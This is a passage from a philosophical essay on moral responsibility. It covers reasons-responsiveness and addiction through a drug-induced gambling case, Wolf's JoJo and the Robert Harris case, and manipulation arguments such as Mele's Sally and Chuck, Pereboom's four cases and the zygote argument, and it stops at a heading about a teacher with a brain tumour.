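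Fischer and Ravizza settle on moderate reasons-responsiveness, which requires regular receptivity and weak reactivity. To be regularly receptive, the agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand. If she regards a £100 fine as a reason to stop, for example, she should regard a £1,000 fine as a better one. To be weakly reactive, she only has to act on a sufficient reason in some possible situation. They require less for reactivity than for receptivity because they think "reactivity is all of a piece", meaning that a process that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any.

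Fischer and Ravizza apply the test to the process, or "mechanism", behind the act rather than to the whole agent. They do so because of a kind of thought experiment that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In a version from Tadros's *Craving and Control* (2023), a man believes that wrongdoers ought to suffer, and expresses delight when one does. Unknown to him, a chip in his brain would have made him express delight if he had not done so for his own reasons. The chip never activates. He could not have behaved differently, yet he seems as responsible as he would be without the chip. The man fails the test if we imagine that he had a good reason to keep quiet, because the chip would then switch on. But if we test only the ordinary thinking that actually led him to express delight, he passes. Fischer and Ravizza add that the mechanism must be the agent's own, and that whether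 it is depends on its history.

This approach helps with a problem that Strawson left unsolved. The treasurer's friends can excuse her gambling while blaming her for the quarrel with her neighbour, because the craving was part of the mechanism that led to the bets but not of what led to the quarrel. But it is often unclear where one mechanism stops and another begins, which is partly why Burdman avoids choosing between the two approaches. If we describe the treasurer's mechanism simply as her practical reasoning, it worked well most of the day. To assess her control over the gambling, we have to test her reasoning with the craving present.

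Suppose one night in the sixth month she is about to transfer £500 to a betting site. We can keep the medicine and the craving the same and vary the reasons against the transfer.

| Added reason against the transfer | Does she recognise it? | What does she do? |
|---|---|---|
| None | She knows the money belongs to the shelter | Makes the transfer |
| The bank will report any transfer to the trustees in the morning | Yes, and she dreads it | Makes the transfer |
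| The shelter's boiler has failed and the repair costs £500 | Yes, and she thinks the transfer even worse than usual | Makes the transfer, in tears |
| Another trustee is sitting beside her | Yes | Waits until he has gone |
| Her daughter needs the £500 that night for an emergency operation | Yes, and nothing seems more important | Pays for the operation |

In this version of the story, the treasurer is regularly receptive, because she recognises all the reasons and ranks them sensibly. She is also weakly reactive, because she would hold back in the last two situations. She was therefore in control, by Fischer and Ravizza's definition, when she made the transfer. Even if she had gone ahead in all five situations, she would still count as in control if some other sufficient reason, however far-fetched, would have stopped her.

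This verdict seems too harsh. An ordinary embezzler would have stopped once he learned that the bank was going to report him, and she would not. Alfred Mele raised a similar objection with the example of a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that he would not leave the house for his daughter's wedding, though he would leave if it were on fire. He is weakly reactive, but it would be unfair to blame him for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that a fire might give him energy he ordinarily lacks, so that a different mechanism would get him out of the house. But if we can explain any success by appealing to a new mechanism, we will not learn much about the old one from the test.

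Tadros raises the related difficulty that the imagined reason may change the capacity we are trying to measure. A trustee sitting beside the treasurer gives her a reason to wait, but his company may also weaken the craving or steady her. If it does, her waiting would not show that she could have resisted when she was alone. Burdman likewise notes that fear of disapproval can improve a person's self-control. Tadros concludes that the tests Moore and others propose overstate responsibility unless they hold constant whatever self-control depends on. This is a reason to distrust the "policeman at the elbow" test, on which a defendant had control if he would not have committed the crime with a police officer beside him. Morse also objects that this test is really about rationality, because someone who offends when he is certain to be caught either has decided that the act is worth the punishment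 or is irrational.

### Are addicts' desires irresistible?

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) contains a well-known example of compulsion. An unwilling addict wants a drug and also wants to refrain from taking it. He wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, a wish Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. The craving moves him anyway, and he feels that a force other than himself has made him take the drug. A willing addict has an equally strong craving but is glad of it. Frankfurt considers him responsible for taking the drug even though he could not have resisted.

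Tadros objects that the willing addict's approval of his craving makes him responsible only if it helps to cause what he does, and it does not if the craving would move him in the same way whatever he thought of it. Tadros proposes that people can be responsible for a wrong either because it comes from their values, judgements or character, or because they failed to control themselves when they could and should have. A craving is somewhat like an itch, because it is uncomfortable and it is pleasant to satisfy. Unlike an itch, it is directed at an object, such as coffee, but a person can crave coffee without making any judgement about it. An unwilling addict can therefore say, with some justification, that the addiction rather than she herself gave rise to the act. She is still responsible if she could and should have resisted.

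Frankfurt imagines an addict who cannot resist his drug, but real addicts may not be like this. Carl Hart and colleagues reported in 2000 that addicts offered a choice between a drug and money sometimes took the money. Burdman cites this study along with evidence from clinics that reward patients for staying abstinent. He adds that even heavy smokers often manage not to smoke on aeroplanes, and that some addicts deliberately go through withdrawal so that a smaller, cheaper dose will have an effect. In surveys used by the psychologist Gene Heyman, many people who were addicted in their twenties stopped without treatment as they grew older.

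The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues from evidence of this kind that addicts take drugs for a purpose, such as relief from misery, and can choose differently if they find other ways of achieving it. This is a good argument against the idea that every addictive craving is irresistible, since a modest payment would be unlikely to stop people from acting on a craving that nobody could resist. But the evidence doesn't show that the same people could have resisted on every other occasion. A man may turn down a dose in a laboratory when offered cash, but be unable to do so alone in the flat where he usually takes the drug.

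On a more extreme view, addicts have full control and simply prefer the drug. Burdman calls this the Pure Choice view, and notes that its supposed defenders usually hold a milder view. Relapse is the main evidence against it. Many addicts know that they are harming themselves and their families, and spend a lot of time and money on treatment. Some take a medicine that will make them sick if they use the drug, and use it anyway. People who have stopped often avoid the friends and places they associate with the drug, because these bring the craving back.

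If a patient who takes the medicine repeatedly fails to carry out a plan she has paid for, and soon regrets each failure, it would be odd to say she is fully in control. A defender of full control could reply that people who relapse have changed their minds and, for the moment, think the drug is worth it. But the patient takes the medicine to prevent that change of mind. Relapse doesn't prove that she couldn't have resisted, since dieters also relapse, but it is better evidence that her control is unreliable.

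### Desires that are hard to resist

A natural compromise is that addicts can resist their desires, but only with great difficulty. It is hard to say, though, how difficult it was in any particular case. Morse complains that nobody has a valid way to measure the strength of a desire, or to distinguish an impulse that a person could not resist from one she merely did not resist. He also imagines a "moneyphile", a law-abiding but exceptionally greedy woman who comes across a large sum of money she could easily steal. Her desire may be as strong as a compulsive gambler's, since he says there is no evidence that abnormal desires are always stronger than normal ones. If the strength of the treasurer's desire excuses her, an equally strong desire should excuse the moneyphile, and few people would accept that.

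It is also unclear why difficulty should excuse. One idea is that a craving resembles a threat, because the addict will suffer if she does not give in. Morse excuses someone who acts under a threat if the threat was unjustified, giving in to it was reasonable enough to be excusable, and she was not responsible for getting into the situation. For example, the law might excuse a person who kills because a gunman will otherwise kill her, but not one who kills because he will otherwise break her arm. The excuse depends on how much harm we may fairly expect people to bear, so her terror alone does not settle whether she is excused.

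Morse extends this test to compulsions. If a compulsive hand-washer rudely walks away to wash while his wife is telling him something important, a charitable wife would excuse him. But if she is choking, he must stay and help, however miserable it makes him. By the same test, the treasurer might have an excuse for placing one small bet with the petty cash, but not for emptying the account, because we expect people to endure a lot of distress rather than leave others without beds.

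Tadros argues that hardship of this kind cannot excuse by itself. If it is severe enough, it justifies the act and no excuse is needed. Otherwise, the agent still has to explain why she failed to do her duty. He agrees with Moore that severe hardship can bring an act closer to being justified, and so leave less to excuse. This seems right, but it helps the treasurer very little, because the residents' loss was so much worse than her distress that the transfers were nowhere near justified. If the craving excuses her, it must have interfered with her ability to act on what she knew, not merely made the right choice more painful.

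Morse doubts that any pure case of compulsion deserves an excuse. He thinks it must be irrational to want to do something harmful so badly that not doing it would be unbearable, so the excuse is really irrationality, not compulsion. He admits that this reasoning may be circular. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is a problem for this view, because the addict seems to judge his situation quite accurately. Even if we called his craving irrational, we still wouldn't know whether he could have resisted it.

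Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, has suggested how a person's control can fail even if no single desire overpowers it. A craving brings distorted thoughts to mind, such as a drinker's thought that one glass will do no harm, or the treasurer's thought that tonight she will win everything back. People can usually recognise such a thought as false and dismiss it. But nobody's self-control works every time, and an addict has to use hers far more often than other people.

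Suppose the treasurer has 20 such thoughts a day and a 99 per cent chance of dismissing each one, independently of the others. Her chance of getting through a day without a lapse is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent. Over 30 days she has 600 such thoughts, and her chance of dismissing them all is about a quarter of one per cent. She could have resisted on each occasion, but she was almost certain to fail eventually. The figures are invented, and real lapses are unlikely to be independent, since one bet tends to lead to another.

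This proposal fits the evidence from both incentives and relapse. A reward gives people a reason to be more careful about dismissing the thoughts, but they will still sometimes fail. The proposal also explains why the treasurer's lapses could involve planning. If she believed for a whole evening that she was about to win the money back, she would have logged in and made the transfer calmly. In that case her failure was partly a failure of receptivity, which supports Morse's suspicion that many supposed problems of control are really problems of rationality.

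The treasurer may still not have a complete excuse. Ordinary embezzlers also tell themselves that they will pay the money back, and we expect them to know better. Her case differs from theirs in degree, because the thought came to her more often and was harder to dismiss.

### Degrees of control and partial excuse

Burdman proposes that a person's degree of control over an act depends on how wide a range of sufficient reasons to act differently she would have responded to. In his example, two men get drunk on beer. Mark drinks occasionally, and John is a severe alcoholic. Both would have stopped if they had believed that one more bottle would kill them, so both had some control. But many lesser reasons would have stopped Mark and not John, so Mark had more control. An early meeting might have been enough for Mark. Strong motivation does not reduce control in this way. A devoted medical student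 may be very hard to distract from her books, but many good reasons would get her to put them down.

This improves on Fischer and Ravizza's threshold, which the treasurer passed because she would have paid for her daughter's operation. We can now say that she had some control, but much less than an ordinary embezzler. We shouldn't put a number on her control, because although she held back in two of the five situations in the table, we could change that proportion by choosing other situations. Burdman mentions two more careful methods. One is to ask in what proportion of relevantly similar situations the person would respond to a sufficient reason, and the other is to ask how different the situation would have to be before she did. He acknowledges that nobody has worked out exactly how to count the situations or measure the differences. We can still make rough comparisons, for example between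 the treasurer during her treatment and the same woman a year earlier.

Control in this sense also depends on circumstances, as Hart's mention of fair opportunity suggests. Burdman, following David Brink and Dana Nelkin, treats control as a product of a person's capacities and her opportunities to use them. Two people with the same craving may differ in control because one has supportive friends and the other lives among people who pressure her to take drugs. The treasurer worked alone and at night, and no one else had to approve the transfers. These conditions made her craving harder to manage, though they would not excuse someone who had no craving.

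How much we should blame someone depends on how much control they had and on how much control we require for full blame. It is reasonable to expect people to try harder when more is at stake, so a craving that fully excuses a broken promise to come home early may only partly excuse a theft. Two people can therefore agree about how much control the treasurer had and still disagree about how much to excuse her.

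Her control also changed over the eight months, so her excuse is stronger for some transfers than for others. In the first weeks the urge was mild, and an awkward question from another trustee would probably have stopped her, so she has little excuse for the money she took then. By the sixth month, when she was alone at night, hardly anything would have stopped her, and she has a strong excuse for those transfers. But the craving was weaker at some hours, and if she had calm mornings when she could see what was happening, she could have asked another trustee to take over the account. If her doctor had never warned her, she had no reason to suspect the medicine, but she didn't need to know the cause to give up the password. She would then be to blame mainly for the early transfers and for keeping quiet on those mornings. Shame may partly excuse her silence, but even if it doesn't, failing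 to ask for help is less serious than freely stealing £60,000.

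## Thought experiments about values produced by upbringing or manipulation

The treasurer's medicine gave her a craving she did not approve of, and her best excuse is that she could not reliably control it. Someone whose upbringing taught him to enjoy cruelty cannot offer that excuse. He may plan carefully, change course when he has a reason to, and feel proud of what he does. If his childhood excuses him at all, it must be because of how he acquired his values or what they prevent him from seeing.

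### JoJo and moral competence

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) imagines JoJo, the favourite son of a brutal dictator. JoJo grows up watching his father at work and later rules in the same way. He imprisons and tortures his subjects because he wants to, and on reflection he is glad to have these desires.

Wolf offers JoJo as a counterexample to what she calls the Real Self View, on which people are responsible for what they do out of desires that they endorse or that fit their values. Frankfurt's work on addiction is one source of this view. The view explains why his unwilling addict has an excuse, since the addict repudiates the desire that moves him. JoJo doesn't repudiate the desires he acts on, so the view implies that he is responsible. Wolf thinks it may still be unfair to blame him.

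Nobody could meet a requirement that a responsible person must have created his own real self. Galen Strawson argues that people choose in light of what already seems worth choosing. If they must be responsible for that as well, they need to have made an earlier choice, and so on without end. Wolf instead requires sanity, which for her includes the ability to tell right from wrong. Ordinary people did not create themselves either, but unlike JoJo, they can notice that some of their values are mistaken and try to correct them. JoJo's upbringing matters only because it left him unable to do this, just as a brain cyst matters, on Morse's view, only if it makes someone unable to reason.

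Philosophers call the missing ability moral competence, the capacity to recognise moral considerations and respond to them. Some philosophers who think blame requires it, including Wallace, appeal to fairness. Blame hurts, and it seems unfair to hurt someone for violating a demand he could not have understood. Watson suggests that resentment is partly a way of communicating a moral demand to the wrongdoer, so it loses its point if he cannot understand that demand. Neil Levy and David Shoemaker argue that an act like JoJo's lacks the kind of meaning that blame responds to. A toddler who scribbles on a war memorial fails to respect the dead, but he does not disrespect them, because he doesn't know what the memorial is for. In their view JoJo, though far more dangerous, is like the toddler in this way.

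### The attributionist reply

The comparison with a toddler is hard to accept, because JoJo knows that the man on the rack is in agony and thinks that this is no reason to stop. Attributionist philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert hold that such a judgement is enough for blame. If an act reflects a contemptuous view of what matters, the victim is entitled to resent it regardless of what formed the agent. Attributionists therefore reject excuses based on a bad upbringing, or on the claim that nobody could expect the agent to see that he was doing wrong. Some of them describe blame as a moral protest, which the prisoner has reason to make even if JoJo will never understand him.

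According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that attributionist blame is too close to merely thinking badly of someone. We may think badly of a man's taste or intelligence without holding him to account for it. But an insult, unlike a lapse of taste, concerns how one person regards another, and JoJo's treatment of his prisoners is much worse than an insult.

The disagreement may partly depend on which thoughts resentment includes. Gideon Rosen thinks it includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. Jada Strabbing thinks it includes the thought that the wrongdoer could have acted with a better will. If either of them is right, it is a mistake to resent JoJo as Wolf describes him. Hieronymi and Talbert suggest that there may also be a simpler kind of resentment, which includes only the thought that the other person showed ill will. If the prisoner's resentment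 of JoJo is of this kind, it would be accurate. This seems a good way to divide the question, since the prisoner can object to JoJo's contempt without claiming that JoJo ought to suffer for failing to see what he could not see.

It is less clear that anyone is like JoJo. A man who complains when someone cheats him has at least some idea of what it is to wrong a person, and may be refusing to apply that idea to his prisoners. Wolf also relied on her view of how most people react to JoJo, but *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility (2010)* reports that experimental data do not seem to support that view.

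### Robert Harris

Few people pity JoJo, because he was a favoured child. Watson's *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987) discusses Robert Harris, a real man whose childhood was dreadful. In San Diego in 1978, Harris abducted two teenage boys because he wanted their car for a bank robbery. He shot them both and then finished their hamburgers. People who know only this are usually horrified. They tend to become more ambivalent when they learn that both parents mistreated him, that he went into youth detention at fourteen, and that his sister remembered him as a sensitive little boy.

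This history softens people's blame but does not clearly remove it. Harris still bore his victims ill will, and his history may even explain why. But he was also a victim, and people find it hard to keep both facts in mind.

Harris's case is also a problem for the idea that blame is a form of communication. If we can blame only people who can take part in moral conversation, then the further someone moves from morality, the stronger his claim to an exemption, and extreme evil would count as an excuse. We can avoid this result by distinguishing between understanding a demand and caring about it. Harris seems to have understood what others expected of him and rejected it. By 2011 Watson allowed that even someone with a serious moral impairment can commit wrongs of the kind that blame concerns, though the impairment may still count against holding him to account.

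Learning about Harris's childhood may also lead people to suspect that, with the same parents, they would have become just as cruel. On Kelly's account this suspicion counts directly in his favour, because she asks people to judge others only by standards they could confidently meet themselves, but on most other accounts it is a reason for humility and not an excuse. The suspicion is hard to test, because many children of violent parents never kill anyone and people cannot know whether they would have been among them.

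### Values implanted overnight

A childhood like Harris's affects what a person wants, what he understands and how well he controls himself, so it is hard to tell which of these effects explains our unease. Philosophers have therefore invented cases in which a person's values change suddenly while the rest of his mind stays much the same. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) surveys these cases, several of which come from Alfred Mele.

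One of Mele's characters, Chuck, enjoys killing people. As a boy he enjoyed torturing animals but had some misgivings, which he freely set out to get rid of. He succeeded, and today he stalks and kills a homeless man. Another character, Sally, went to bed last night as one of the kindest people on earth, with a character that ruled out even a desire to injure anyone seriously. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased her values and replaced them with Chuck's. She wakes with her memories intact and is surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George. But the desire fits all her other values, and she sees no good reason to resist it. That afternoon she carries out a careful plan and kills him.

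Many people think that Chuck is to blame and Sally is not, although by the afternoon they have much the same values and may be equally good at recognising and acting on reasons. One possible explanation is that Sally lacks moral competence. If Chuck's values prevent her from seeing why she should spare George, she has Wolf's excuse. But then Chuck may have the same excuse for today's murder, and we would have to blame him instead for what he did to his own character years ago.

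Mele also reverses the example. Suppose the psychologists give Chuck the values Sally had, and he spends the next day doing charitable work that would once have been unthinkable to him. Theories like Wolf's require only the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Chuck now has this ability, and some defenders of these theories agree that he deserves praise. But many people think he deserves no more credit for his kindness than Sally deserves blame for her cruelty. If they are right, how someone acquired her values can affect whether she deserves praise or blame, even if she is morally competent.

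Some philosophers question whether the woman who wakes up is still Sally. If she is a new person, Sally killed no one and needs no excuse. Mele argues that people can survive such changes. Sally's memories and her surprise at the new desire support his view, since a newly created person would have no earlier character for the desire to conflict with.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument targets compatibilists, who believe that people can be morally responsible even if determinism is true. In each case, Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons, and he meets the conditions for responsibility that compatibilists usually propose. He wants to kill her, the act fits his character, and he approves of the desire that moves him. He can take moral considerations into account, and he would have acted differently given different reasons.

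In Pereboom's Case 1, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. They know this will lead him to decide to kill her, and he would not have done so without it. In an earlier version, they could produce his mental states from moment to moment. Critics objected that Plum would hardly be an agent under such control, so Pereboom changed the case to a single intervention.

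In Case 2, the neuroscientists create Plum and program him at the start of his life so that, thirty years later, he will reason egoistically and kill White. They don't intervene after the programming.

In Case 3, Plum's community trains him rigorously in egoistic reasoning when he is young, and the training leads him to the same decision without any intervention by neuroscientists.

In Case 4, Plum grows up in the usual way in a deterministic world. The distant past and the laws of nature fix his genes, his surroundings and finally his decision.

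Pereboom expects readers to think that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is enough to make Plum responsible. In his view, the best explanation of the first three verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does. This is also true in Case 4, so Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible there either.

### The zygote argument

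Mele's zygote case involves no training or brain surgery. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and all its laws, so she can work out which fertilised egg will grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles that egg, atom by atom, inside a woman called Mary. The child, Ernie, develops normally and has excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks rationally about what to do, judges a certain act to be best, and does it. In Todd's version the act is a murder.

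De Marco and Cyr set out the reasoning common to such arguments, which for Ernie runs as follows:

1. Ernie is not morally responsible for the murder.
2. There is no difference relevant to responsibility between Ernie and an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. Therefore, ordinary people in a deterministic world are not morally responsible for what they do.

This argument does not show that anyone actually lacks responsibility, since determinism may be false. Pereboom reaches that conclusion by arguing separately that even if determinism is false, people lack the kind of free will that responsibility requires.

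### Holding the manipulated person responsible

Michael McKenna calls a reply "hard-line" if it accepts that there is no relevant difference between a manipulated person and an ordinary one, and insists that the manipulated person is responsible. Frankfurt takes this line with almost every case. He thinks responsibility depends on the structure of a person's will at the time of acting, not on whether nature or a neuroscientist produced it, since nobody controls the circumstances that first shape them.

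McKenna's version is more cautious. He begins with Case 4, where Plum is a normal adult who can feel remorse or pride about the killing. Someone who has not made up her mind about determinism has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, so she should be undecided about him. If there are no relevant differences between the cases, as Pereboom says, she should be undecided about Case 1 too. This removes the certainty Pereboom's argument began with, that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, though it does not show that he is responsible.

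Hard-liners also point to real people whose values change in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. Some new parents and religious converts report such changes, and watching a parent die slowly of cancer may shape a child's adult character. We still hold these people responsible. However, a new father usually keeps most of his old values and has many chances to reflect on the new ones, while Sally wakes up with nothing left of her old character by which to judge her new values.

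Dwayne Moore (2024), in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, attacks this position with a series of cases about a mad scientist. In the first, the scientist takes over only Plum's arm and makes it shoot White, though Plum has no wish to kill her. Everyone agrees that Plum is not responsible. In each later case the scientist intervenes one step further back in the chain of causes, until he is working on Plum's brain. Moore thinks we can see by then that Plum is not responsible for that killing either. But compatibilists have a reason to stop accepting this verdict partway along the series. Plum's own thinking plays no part in the killing when the scientist moves the arm, but it does when he intervenes before Plum starts to deliberate. Compatibilists think this difference also matters in ordinary life.

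A milder form of the hard line holds that Plum is still to blame, but less so. Montminy and Tinney argue that doing the right thing is harder for Plum in Case 1 than for a normal person, because he would refrain from killing in only a small proportion of similar situations, which is similar to how Burdman measures control. McKenna has suggested instead that manipulated people are fully responsible for what they do, but for fewer things. On this view, Chuck and Sally are both to blame for committing murder, but Chuck is also to blame for having made himself a murderer.

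Todd argues that even a reduction in blame is enough to refute compatibilism. If Ernie is less to blame because of Diana, and he does not differ in any relevant way from ordinary determined people, then determinism makes everyone less to blame. Capes and Tierney reply that compatibilists can accept this, because compatibilism requires only that determined people can be blameworthy, not that they are as blameworthy as they would be without determinism. If determinism reduced everyone's blame equally, it would still make sense to blame an ordinary embezzler more than the treasurer.

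### Looking for a relevant difference

Soft-line replies accept that the manipulated person is not responsible but deny that an ordinary person whose actions are determined is in the same position. One difference is that Plum and Ernie are carrying out somebody else's plan. William Lycan says we object to such cases because the victim is another person's puppet. Natural causes have no plans, so determinism by itself does not make anyone a puppet.

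De Marco and Cyr describe a similar case without a manipulator. Natalie is as gentle as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm passes over her house at night. The storm changes her values just as the psychologists changed Sally's, and the next day she kills her neighbour. If Natalie is not to blame, the excuse cannot depend on a manipulator's intentions. Xiaofei Liu resists this reasoning with a case in which random radio signals from a machine that nobody designed or controls shape Plum's character throughout his childhood. Liu thinks that Plum is responsible, because these signals are no different from the other natural causes that shape people.

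De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, replies that the verdict depends on details that Liu leaves open. If the signals are one influence among many, and Plum can think about the values they encourage, he may be as responsible as anyone else. The case is different if the signals suddenly replace his values the day before he kills White. De Marco's reply seems right, and it suggests that the relevant difference is how the change affected the person, not who or what caused it.

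Theories that develop this idea are called bypassing views. Adults can usually assess their values, endorse them, and keep or revise them, but the psychologists changed Sally's values without engaging any of these capacities. Bypassing alone cannot excuse someone, though, because it happens all the time. In one of Mele's examples, Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator flashes hidden messages at him that give him a resistible urge to eat one, and he gives in about five per cent of the time. He seems as responsible for eating those snacks as he would be if the urges had arisen naturally.

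Whatever difference a soft-line reply proposes, someone can also construct a new case that lacks it. Suppose the problem in Case 1 is that the neuroscientists override an adult's existing character. Diana does all her work before Ernie is born, so he has no existing character to override. Khoury, who takes the hard line, complains that soft-line replies merely delay "the inevitable". But a new case threatens the soft-line reply only if people still judge that the victim is not responsible, and they may be less sure about Ernie than about Sally. De Marco and Cyr note that many philosophers take the soft line on some cases and the hard line on others. This is reasonable, since different forms of manipulation may affect responsibility differently.

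Determinism may not be what troubles people about these cases. De Marco and Cyr adapt an example from Mele in which psychologists replace Paru's kindness, as they replaced Sally's. Until the last moment it is undetermined whether she will kill one neighbour, kill the other, or faint. She kills the first. If she is not to blame, determinism cannot be the reason. Stephen Kearns argues that if manipulation itself removes responsibility, then it is a relevant difference between manipulated people and people who are merely determined. If it does not, Pereboom should be able to make his point without it. But when Kearns describes determined people whom nobody has manipulated, they seem perfectly responsible.

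Todd answers that manipulation helps us notice that something else makes the agent unfree. Matheson (2018), in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, objects that we judged the victim not to be responsible because other people secretly controlled her. If we then learn that their control was irrelevant, we have lost our reason for the judgement. However, Matheson does not think this saves compatibilism. If a victim meets every condition that compatibilists have proposed and is still not responsible, those conditions are inadequate, even if we can conclude nothing about ordinary people. Compatibilists who agree that Sally is not to blame must therefore say what she lacks.

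### Theories that look at a person's history

One answer comes from Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process behind an act be the agent's own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which involves coming to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world and whom others may fairly praise or blame for them. This view must rest on appropriate evidence. Children normally develop it as their parents hold them to account. Sally took responsibility for the way she used to make decisions, but not for the one the psychologists installed overnight.

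This explains why Sally is excused, but it does not excuse JoJo, who presumably grew up seeing himself as a powerful agent with a good claim to his subjects' praise. Nor does it excuse Ernie, whose childhood was normal. Fischer accepts this result for Ernie and argues that we should hold him responsible, as McKenna argues about Plum. The case is harder if the psychologists also make Sally believe that she is responsible. Fischer and Ravizza can answer that she did not acquire this belief from appropriate evidence, but they then have to explain why a child's belief has better support, since his parents and teachers produced it too.

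Mele proposes a narrower condition. As De Marco restates it, without mentioning a manipulator, nobody is directly responsible for an act if all of the following were true:

1. For years, her values had ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having had those values.
3. A very recent process, to which she did not consent and for which she was not responsible, bypassed her capacities and suddenly and radically changed her values, so that the act became attractive.
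4. As a result, either only the new values gave her any ability to refrain, or she could not bring herself to refrain, given those values.

The inability in the last clause is like the one Martin Luther reportedly expressed when he said, "Here I stand, I can do no other". Luther could move and reason normally, but he saw so clearly what he should do that he could not choose the alternative.

Sally and Natalie meet all four conditions, so neither is to blame. Carl does not, because his values never changed. JoJo and Ernie don't either, because they had no earlier values for anyone to erase. Mele's condition therefore doesn't excuse someone whose values come from his upbringing. It can seem arbitrary to excuse a woman who loses her good values but not a man who never had a chance to acquire any. But Mele proposes only one way of lacking responsibility, and JoJo may have Wolf's excuse instead.

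Mele's condition also applies to the version of the treasurer's case in which the medicine makes her contemptuous of the residents. Suppose she had spent years building up her concern for them, and the medicine destroyed it within a week. If nothing else in her character could have held her back, she is not to blame for the first transfers. But if she still valued her reputation for honesty, and that could have stopped her, the condition would not excuse her. It is also unclear how long the excuse would last, because the change is very recent in the first month but no longer recent by the eighth. By then she may have had many opportunities to ask what had happened to her, though someone content with her new values has little reason to ask.

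### Can a manipulator blame his victim?

In *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012), Todd approaches Ernie's case from Diana's side. Once she has arranged for Ernie to commit a murder, it would be outrageous for her to blame him for it. To avoid distractions about Diana's own bad character, Todd replaces her with an all-knowing and perfectly good God, who creates a deterministic world and foresees every act in it. He argues as follows:

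1. God cannot blame us for wrong acts that he has determined us to perform, even if we meet all the conditions that compatibilists propose.
2. The best explanation of this is that determinism rules out responsibility.
3. Therefore, determinism rules out responsibility.

A compatibilist might say that Ernie is blameworthy but that God lacks the moral standing to blame him. Philosophers often say this of hypocrites. A burglar whose own house is burgled cannot properly complain about the thief, but other people can. King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, describes a public service announcement in which a father shouts at his son for using drugs, and the son answers that he learned it by watching his father. In King's view, the father does blame his son, but without justification.

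Todd rejects this reply. He argues that a blamer who was involved in somebody's wrong act loses her standing to blame only if her involvement was itself wrong or reduced the other person's freedom. God did nothing wrong, since he was creating the best possible world. And compatibilists cannot say that he reduced Ernie's freedom.

King answers with a case in which the blamer has done nothing wrong. Charlie knows that Linus is trying to lose weight and has a weakness for sweets, but takes him to dinner next door to a wonderful ice cream shop, perhaps reasonably expecting him to resist. Linus buys ice cream, and Charlie scolds him. Linus's family may criticise him for breaking his promise, but it seems unfair for Charlie to do so. Linus can call Charlie's criticism unfair without denying that he chose freely. King concludes that Charlie can be partly responsible for the lapse even though Linus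 is wholly responsible for it, and that something similar may be true of God and Ernie's murder.

King also points out that Todd's explanation covers too much, because if Ernie is not responsible, anyone who blames him is mistaken. Yet it seems especially wrong for God to blame him, and God's part in the murder explains this better than determinism does. Some critics add that the murder may not have been wrong at all if the best possible world had to include it. King's reply to Todd is convincing, but it does not show that Ernie is blameworthy. We could still think, for Pereboom's reasons, that nobody should blame him.

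The point about standing also applies to upbringing. JoJo's father could not decently reproach him for his cruelty, and Harris's parents were in no position to condemn what he became, but the families of Harris's victims may still have had a right to blame him. If a society neglected or brutalised a wrongdoer as a child, the better conclusion may be that certain people and institutions are in a poor position to blame him, though people who learn of his childhood sometimes conclude that he is not to blame.

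### From invented cases to real discoveries

A philosopher can stipulate that Sally was kind, that the psychologists replaced all her values, and that the new values led to the murder, but someone investigating a real case has to find these things out. Friends may remember a defendant as gentler than he was, and he has an obvious motive to say that he changed. A scan or a prescription can show when a cause was present, but not what the person valued before and afterwards.

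Invented cases are still useful for finding out which facts would matter, because we can change one feature at a time, which is rarely possible with a real person. If we judge Natalie and Sally alike, for example, it does not matter to their excuse whether anyone intended the change. Suppose the trustees discovered that an enemy had been putting the treasurer's drug in her tea. They would have someone else to blame, and they could stop asking whether she had ignored a doctor's warning. But they would learn nothing new about how strong her craving was, and the enemy's malice would add nothing to her excuse beyond the drug's effect on her.

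Deliberately tampering with someone's brain does not automatically excuse what that person later does. In Matheson's example, neuroscientists secretly remove a few of a woman's childhood memories, and she later sends someone a rude email. It is unclear why losing those memories should excuse the email.

Thought experiments are a poor guide to how often such changes happen. Real influences usually leave much of a person's character in place, and people take part in their own upbringing by accepting some lessons and resisting others. Pereboom's Case 3 is the closest of the four to Harris's life, but it assumes that the training made the murder inevitable, and no study of violent families could show that about one man. Research usually shows at most that people with a similar history are more likely to commit crimes.

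Our reactions to the strangest cases may also be unreliable. McKenna suggests that intuitions about responsibility developed alongside ordinary practices, so we should expect them to be inconclusive about remote-controlled brains and goddesses. Sally's case is probably safer to reason from than Ernie's, because people have long had some experience of friends whose characters changed abruptly after an injury or illness. In such a case, investigators can compare the person with her earlier self by reading her letters, talking to old colleagues and looking at how she used to treat the people she has now harmed. JoJo has only ever had the character his father gave him, so they would have to find out directly whether he can understand what is wrong with torture. They could ask him why he objects when someone hurts him, and whether he can see that his prisoners object for the same reason.

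## Patients whose wrongdoing was traced to a brain disorder or a drug

Neurologists sometimes meet patients whose conduct changed after an illness, much as Sally's changed overnight. Unlike Sally, these patients have medical records and relatives who remember them, and a few changed back after treatment. The best known is a 40-year-old schoolteacher in Virginia, whom the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described in a 2003 case report.

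### The teacher with a tumour

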